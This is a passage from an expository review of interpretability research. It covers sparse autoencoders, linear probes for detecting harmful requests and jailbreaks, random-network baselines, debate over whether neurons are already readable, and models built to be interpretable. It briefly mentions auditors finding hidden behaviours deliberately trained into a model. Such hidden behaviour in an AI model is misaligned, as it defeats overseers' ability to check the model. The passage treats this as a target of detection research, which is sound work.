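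All four designs rebuilt the activations about equally well, accounting for 71 per cent of the variation. (The dictionaries for Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent.) But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The design that keeps the *k* largest strengths recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally frequent, it recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three recovered almost none.

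Features with random directions may be harder or easier to find than those in a language model, so these percentages don't transfer to Sonnet or GPT-4. But the experiment shows that a dictionary can rebuild activations well and still miss most of the features behind them, even when it has enough entries to represent them all.

### Losing to a simpler method

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests from users. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the request by the total. Training a probe takes little more than a set of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

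They expected the probe to do better on requests like those in its training data. The harder test used new datasets, new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request), and harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. A probe with thousands of weights might have learned quirks of the training data, while a few well-chosen features should capture harmful intent itself.

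The probe again did best, scoring above 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single feature could separate even the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the probe. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

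Smith and colleagues acknowledged several possible explanations. The model may not treat harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have a feature for it. Or the feature may exist but the autoencoder failed to learn it. They did not consider their result decisive, but other groups had reported similar failures, and DeepMind's team reduced its work on the method.

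One of those groups initially hoped for the opposite result. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers repeatedly found what looked like an advantage for sparse autoencoders, but it disappeared once they built a good enough simple method for comparison.

### Readable features in random networks

A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other texts, and researchers use its accuracy as the feature's interpretability score.

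The scores given to explanations of features can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One common method gives the explanation "the word stop" a high score, even though the feature is inactive in many other phrases containing that word.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic problem. The researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. These networks have learned nothing and produce gibberish. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations and scored 100 features from each. The features often scored about as well as those from the trained models, particularly in the larger networks.

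The likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. Even in a random network, a word tends to produce a similar pattern of activations each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn an entry for it. "The word Tuesday" is then a correct explanation of the entry, but we can see that a text contains the word without looking inside the network. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random pattern every time it appeared, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

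Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction change but kept its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more, where 1 means identical. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine when each entry is active.

| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
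|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second version is less random than it sounds. If a real feature is at right angles to an entry's starting point, the entry can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its start and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version may therefore have learned quite a lot. But if such an autoencoder scores about the same on the tests as a fully trained one, a good score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the features the model uses.

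### A test against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported areas of its brain that predicted the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness and proposes a statistical remedy.

The idea is to run the whole analysis again on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question. A researcher makes *B* copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The result is a p-value, the usual statistical measure of how easily chance could have produced a finding:

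*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none do, *p* is about 0.01.

The paper tries this test on linear probes, the simple method that beat sparse autoencoders at DeepMind. Probes on any layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing. But they didn't do significantly better on any layer than probes on randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A probe that fails this test may still be a good detector, since the information is there to use, but it doesn't show that the network worked the information out, because much of it was already in the words.

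Applying the test to sparse autoencoders takes more computation, because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one powerful chip to train each of their autoencoders, on models with 2 and 8 billion weights. At that rate, twenty random networks, about the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, would take ten days on one chip. Few organisations could afford to run the test on a dictionary the size of GPT-4's.

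Passing the test wouldn't settle which explanation is right, either, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem. Sonnet's dictionaries divide San Francisco into one, two or eleven features, depending on the dictionary, and the method can't determine which of these divisions, if any, Sonnet uses. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

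### What the method is still good for

Defenders can point out that features from trained and random networks do differ, even where their scores don't. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers depend less on a single word in trained models, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things, but not in random networks. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure about chess from trained networks than from random ones. No random network could have produced the effects that the code-error feature had on Sonnet. The critics mostly accept this, but object that the usual scores can't distinguish a feature like that from one that merely marks a word.

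Another defence is that the faults lie in current designs and better ones will fix them. The four designs in the test with invented features performed very differently, which supports this. But one of the three that did badly was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Smith and colleagues had cited as a recent sign of progress. They admit that it is extremely hard to tell which faults are fundamental.

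The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find things nobody was looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Smith and colleagues examined the autoencoder features that best separated their harmful and harmless requests, and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe that later performed best. Another group found similar faults by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, so the autoencoder was convenient here but may not have been necessary.

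*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work like this from its demands because the work is meant to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways. Anthropic's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used a related method, followed this pattern. These tests can confirm that a feature behaves as labeled, but they can't reveal features missing from the dictionary.

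In late 2026, researchers were still trying to fix the method's basic faults. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) proposes repairs to the design that keeps the *k* largest strengths, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes replacing autoencoders with sparse coding, an older technique, to get more consistent concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary can work well even if its features aren't reproducible. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary can't conclude much about the model, because a second or larger dictionary might contain one.

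## The claim that most neurons are already readable

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly a misreading. He thinks people can read most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, one of the main reasons to expect larger models to be harder to understand no longer holds.

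Cammarata calls the essay, which runs to nearly 26,000 words, a working hypothesis. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman praised it and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". There is money at stake, because Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

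### Cats, cars and a V shape

The most famous tangled neuron, in the 2014 image network InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This is easy to test in principle, because a V shape on other objects should also activate the neuron. If only cats and cars activated it, "V shape" would just be a description made up to fit both.

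Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019 and used to introduce the idea of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. His finding removes a piece of evidence that persuaded many people, though it doesn't show that superposition never happens.

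The more important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added design changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, up from almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should instead use the same neuron for unrelated things.

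Few other studies change a network's size while keeping so much else the same, so this result is considerable evidence against the forecast. But "easy to interpret" is largely the judgement of someone who has studied these neurons for years. Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on randomly chosen units and found several newer designs no more readable than the original InceptionV1. Cammarata's changes may work better than those in the newer designs, or an expert's standard may be easier to meet than a test on people unfamiliar with the neurons. Running the same test on the retrained network would help show which explanation is right.

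Contrary evidence comes from AlexNet, an older image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares its neurons with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The neurons gave less complete explanations, and people found them harder to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the kind of design faults he blames for the mess in InceptionV1. The result would then be weak evidence about newer networks.

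### How a neuron acquires several jobs

In language models, Cammarata counts *poles* instead of neurons, because a neuron's activation in most current models can be positive or negative. In the original transformer, it is either positive or zero. Most current models compute the activation by multiplying two totals. One acts as a gate and lets very little through unless it is positive, while the other can have either sign. If the gate lets through 2, the activation is 6 when the other total is 3 and −6 when it is −3.

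The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the token's list. A positive activation pushes the token's list in one direction, and a negative activation pushes it in the opposite direction. These are the neuron's two poles, and each can have a different function. Such a neuron would appear to have two unrelated functions to someone who ignored the sign.

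Cammarata's team made preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. The remaining 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A model of this size has more than 1.5 million neurons and twice as many poles, so even 2 per cent would be over 60,000 poles.

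The offshoots can make a neuron look tangled. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization*, and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. He had described the idea with colleagues in 2021, but had not yet watched neurons grow over training. He now reports that he has found it everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too were growing to detect related things.

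A few associations can connect almost any two topics, so a link found afterwards between two things a neuron responds to is weak evidence for this kind of explanation. The order in which the neuron began responding to them is better evidence. If it had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the explanation would be wrong.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people around him and to MAGA hats. Each neuron has one job if the auditor ignores weak activations, but several related jobs if the auditor counts them.

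Mistakes in the tools can also make a neuron look less readable than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to some unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Counting strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that nearer 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He kept a headline figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

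### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

The figures were very different in 2023. Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, OpenAI published a project that Cammarata had started, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The researchers scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, as others later did with sparse autoencoder features. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. Later tests found high error rates even among the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about, and little evidence that the neurons had the effects one would expect from their explanations.

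The model, the tools and the threshold have all changed since then. Qwen3-32B is about twenty times as large as GPT-2 XL and has gated neurons, which GPT-2 XL lacks.

Earlier tools labeled a neuron after a single pass over some texts, while newer ones use agents that propose a label, test it and revise it. *NeuronScope (2026)* describes one such system. Its explanations predicted activations better than those of single-pass methods on three open models, but it still treats many neurons as polysemantic and writes a separate explanation for each meaning.

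Researchers have also begun to study how a neuron affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for a prompt about password cracking and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both, which is the only obvious link between them, as the password tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

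The threshold may matter as much as either of these. In 2023 a label had to predict a neuron's activations, whereas in Cammarata's audit a pole needs one main job. A neuron could pass the audit but fail the earlier test if its strong activations are all about the *Titanic* and its weak ones follow no clear pattern. So we can't tell from the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent how much clearer neurons have become. Auditing GPT-2 XL with the new tools and scoring Qwen3-32B by the 2023 method would separate the causes.

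### What the companion paper measured

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, appeared on 10 November. Its main results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, so the essay's claim of similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, still rests mostly on Cammarata's word. The essay had said that the companion would cover those results in more detail.

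The model has a *mixture-of-experts* design. In each layer, a small component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the other experts are inactive for that token. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent. Weak activations are the hardest to describe, so the model is easier to interpret if it can mostly do without them.

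They then tried to find out what each neuron is for by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had far more effect than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and the words "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending. Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the one in the essay's title, and write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

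Finally, they had agents write a description of each neuron they tested and gave it to another model. Using the description, that model could:

- tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text
- write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens
- estimate a neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

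The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5 per cent of the time, both for passages that activate it and for those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also about 5,000 that don't. Fewer than 2 per cent of the passages picked out would activate the neuron. The 73 per cent is better evidence, because it depends on whether the description captures what the model uses the neuron for.

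Other researchers had reached similar conclusions before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Working with neurons also avoids one source of error, because it doesn't require training a second network.

### A smaller share of a larger number

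The companion paper's sparsity figures come from one model, so they can't show how sparsity changes as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed every model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token.

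Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest had 36 times as many neurons in total, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Weights | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
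| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is some of the best evidence so far on whether size makes a model harder to understand. The number of neurons that matter grows in every family, though more slowly than the number of weights. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about twenty working weeks to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind one token of the largest Gemma model. That overstates the work needed to explain a particular answer, because many of those neurons probably do routine processing that has little to do with that answer. An agent could read the labels much faster, but someone would have to trust its summary.

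inneratom-ai also raise two doubts about the companion paper. Tigges and colleagues left alone one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8, although a better way of choosing which to keep brings this down to 12.

The other doubt is that a neuron may look specialised because the router has already sorted the tokens that reach it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and the result may not apply to it, because its router depends much less on which token it is handling. inneratom-ai has also promised a separate test of the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main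 job.

### What the critics dispute

The best-known objections came within days of the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts has also defended the field, arguing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that it is unfair to say that interpretability has led to no improvements in AI. Cammarata had already called his claims a working hypothesis, so the two largely agree that the idea was unproven. The companion paper has since supplied measurements for one model, so "hunch" is less apt than it was in October.

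Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. The International Business Times reported that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

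Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This is a significant concession, because every neuron in a model could have a clear function while the model's important computations depend on combinations that nobody has described.

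Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but not about the whole network. Linsefors expects a network that is using nearly all its capacity to squeeze extra features into the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer, because there is much more need to save space there than in the neurons. Making features share neurons would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the sharing saved. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a network into its working parts found fewer active parts in the modules that contain the neurons than there are neurons, which is hard to reconcile with several features sharing each neuron.

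If Linsefors is right, people could read the neurons but would still have trouble following what passes between them, because each neuron takes its input from the shared list, which every earlier part of the network has added to.

### Labelled parts and explained behaviour

Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be reasonable estimates because they measure different things. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and researchers have correctly labelled 900 of them. Those 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs that might affect each other. If the researchers have worked out how the neurons in 50 of those pairs interact, they have labelled 90 per cent of the neurons but explained 0.01 per cent of the possible connections. Hilton may have been counting something else, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's workings people understand.

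Cammarata's figure is also an estimate of how many poles have one main job. It doesn't mean that anyone has written and checked labels for 90 per cent of them. The figure leaves out attention, which includes the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla.

Small errors in labels also add up when an explanation depends on many parts. Suppose each label has a 97 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that every label in a chain of 100 parts is right is

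0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or about 5 per cent. With labels that are right 90 per cent of the time, it is about 1 in 38,000. To have an even chance of getting the whole chain right, each label would need to be right 99.3 per cent of the time.

This is too pessimistic in some respects. Networks often have several parts that do similar work, so one wrong label may not spoil the explanation. A label can also be slightly wrong and still good enough. Researchers can test the most important parts by changing them and observing the effect, as Anthropic's team did when studying how Claude adds numbers. People could check a hundred labels this way by hand, but not hundreds of thousands.

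Facts are an encouraging case because the labels on individual neurons helped to explain a model's answers, even though the answers were spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds it. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and a person could see why they were there.

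Labels can also be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to look for harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than a trained classifier at detecting harmful requests, and unlike neurons, they have to be trained separately from the model.

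testingthewaters proposes a stricter test of both Goodfire texts, which is whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. A label such as "the text is about Colorado" usually fails it, because anyone can see that the text is about Colorado. testingthewaters would like to see the test on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, for example, researchers could write down which neurons should be active if the model is about to comply, then check new prompts before it has written a word of its reply.

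## Language models built to be readable

So far, researchers have looked for readable parts in finished models, sometimes by fitting dictionaries to them. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, so any readability is a side effect, as it may be with grouped-query attention. Some groups now also reward readability during training. If they could make a model that was both readable and highly capable, the opacity of today's models would result from how developers train them rather than from their capability.

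### Predictions made from concepts

The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from a company called Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who built it, explain their method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Before training began, they had another language model tag 44 million passages of text, and they grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, which include subjects, techniques and styles of writing. A smaller model then labelled every passage in a training set of over a trillion tokens.

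The names seem sensible. In a pilot study, people saw only the words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fit those words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written.

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's list of numbers goes straight to the step that scores every token in the vocabulary. Steerling has a *concept module* in between, which divides the list into three parts:

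list = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Each concept has a direction and a strength, as in a sparse autoencoder, but here the strength is between 0 and 1. The model learns the discovered concepts during training to cover what the named ones miss. There are about three times as many discovered concepts as named ones, and they start without names. The scoring step only multiplies and adds, so every token's score divides exactly into the same three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to a token.

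The three parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. They would add up even if the concepts were useless, so training has to keep the remainder small. Madsen and colleagues train the discovered concepts to account for as much of the list as possible, and they randomly delete parts of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

### What the module costs

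Steerling averages 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size average between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent, with a mean of 57.8. Madsen and colleagues say Steerling is within about 10 per cent of the other models, and point out that those models' builders used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap is wider among models trained to follow instructions, with Steerling averaging 33.6 per cent on six tests and five other models averaging 45.4.

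The gap may have causes other than readability. Steerling's training data contained little mathematics or code. The model also learns by filling in hidden tokens, and the researchers hid too many of them late in the main training run. They could have isolated the module's effect by training the same 8-billion-weight model without it, but they made that comparison only with smaller models. There, the module reduced performance by a small, constant amount across a thousandfold range of computation.

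The models with the module improved slightly faster as computation increased, but Madsen and colleagues don't count this as a benefit. The concept library is the same size for every model, so the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights but only 4 per cent of Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that mostly disappears as they grow.

They also tried removing the remainder, so that every prediction had to come from the concepts. This hurt the model's performance enough that they put the remainder back.

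### A scaling law for readability

The claim that matters most for the forecast is that readability improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures, and all four improved with computation, both in models like Steerling and in ordinary left-to-right models with the module added. They fitted each measure to the law

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* · *C*^(−β)

where *C* is the computation used in training and *e* is the value that the measure approaches as computation grows without limit. *A* sets the size of the gap between the measure and that value, and β sets how fast the gap closes. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise.

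As an illustration, take the share of each prediction that comes from concepts. The fitted values for models like Steerling are *e* = 1 and β = 0.134, and the published forecast implies that *A* is about 99. Steerling's training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, so the law gives

1 − 99 × (7.6 × 10²²)^(−0.134) ≈ 0.915.

With ten times as much computation, the share would rise to about 0.938. Halving the gap of 0.085 would take about 180 times as much (2^(1 ÷ 0.134)).

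Concepts accounted for 87.6 per cent of Steerling's prediction, which Madsen and colleagues call close to the forecast of 91.5 per cent. But the part that doesn't come from concepts was 12.4 per cent instead of the forecast 8.5. According to the law, a model trained with about a seventeenth of Steerling's computation should have reached the same 87.6 per cent.

They also fitted a second law that treats model size and the amount of training data separately, and this law explains the differences between the small models better. In this version, larger models are mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more data mainly improves the match between concepts and their names. They measured that match by having a language model judge whether each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept promotes most.

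| Measure | Better if | Forecast from computation | Forecast from size and data | Steerling | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of prediction from concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and names (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

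In the long run, the first law allows the concepts' share to approach 1, while the second caps it at 0.864, which Steerling has already passed. Madsen and colleagues warn that some of these limits are only bounds. Late in training, they also made changes so that the model would rely more on concepts, so Steerling isn't a clean test of either law. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the overlap between concepts was better than predicted. That is true of the first law's prediction, but the second law's prediction was much lower.

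The detection error is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage. If ten were present, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,000, would have an error of about 0.0028, not far above Steerling's 0.002.

### What the measures leave out

The measure of how much of a prediction comes from concepts ignores whether each contribution raises or lowers the score. Suppose the named concepts add 6 to the score for "Austin", the discovered concepts subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1, for a total of 2. The measure attributes 11 ÷ 12, or 92 per cent, of the prediction to concepts, even though removing the remainder would halve the score. It also counts discovered concepts as well as named ones, so the names may leave much of the share unexplained.

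A larger omission is that the module doesn't explain what Steerling's attention and neurons compute, all of which happens before the module divides up the result. It might show that a concept for Texas contributed to "Austin", but it can't show how the network got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim "that the entire model is human-understandable". They also warn that a concept can carry information its name doesn't mention, as when a concept called "sports" also encodes gender.

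One way to test a concept's name is to add the concept's direction to the model's activations and see whether the text changes to match. When the researchers first tried this, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added. They then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the results improved. The training makes the concepts more useful for controlling the model, but it weakens the test as evidence of what the concepts do in ordinary use.

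Guide Labs concludes that the opacity of today's most capable systems "is not a law of nature". The company sells models built to be readable, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its evidence is that larger models handle the same set of concepts better. This is partly to be expected, because a larger model has longer lists of numbers, with more room to keep 33,000 directions apart. A more capable model may also need concepts that nobody put in the library.

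### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This makes it hard for a neuron to share a concept with many others, and leaves fewer connections for a person to follow.

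The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

Python requires the quotation mark that closes a piece of text to match the one that opened it, and one circuit predicts the right closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the quoted text, where that signal makes the model more likely to predict the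 matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a failure that nobody had seen is strong evidence for an explanation, and few explanations of larger models have passed such a test.

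The researchers studied only three circuits this closely. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day to study. They think someone could find the quotation-mark circuit just by reading the weights, because its main parts have only 41 connections. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

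When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights, or connections, fixed made it more readable and more capable.

But the researchers couldn't keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers think the models are unlikely ever to match the leading systems. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still wrote that readability becomes hard to preserve at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

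### Checking the small circuits

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories and mostly found smaller circuits too. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which a phrase about a woman should be followed by "when" and one about a man by "is". The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, using about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing between "she" and "he".

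In another task, the model had to choose the right pronoun for the first of two people. All the prompts Drori used to find the circuit had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's pronoun. The search often found a circuit that failed whenever both people were the same sex, although the full model got 81 per cent of those prompts right. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori also switched parts off completely instead of freezing them at their average, which may have made the circuits less accurate.

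Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule held reliably on new text.

In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between a sparse model and an ordinary one that Drori trained with the same design. In the sparse model 9.6 per cent passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have failed because the rules could refer only to particular tokens and their neighbours, and not to meaning. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but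 not what it does.

### Rudin's case for simple models

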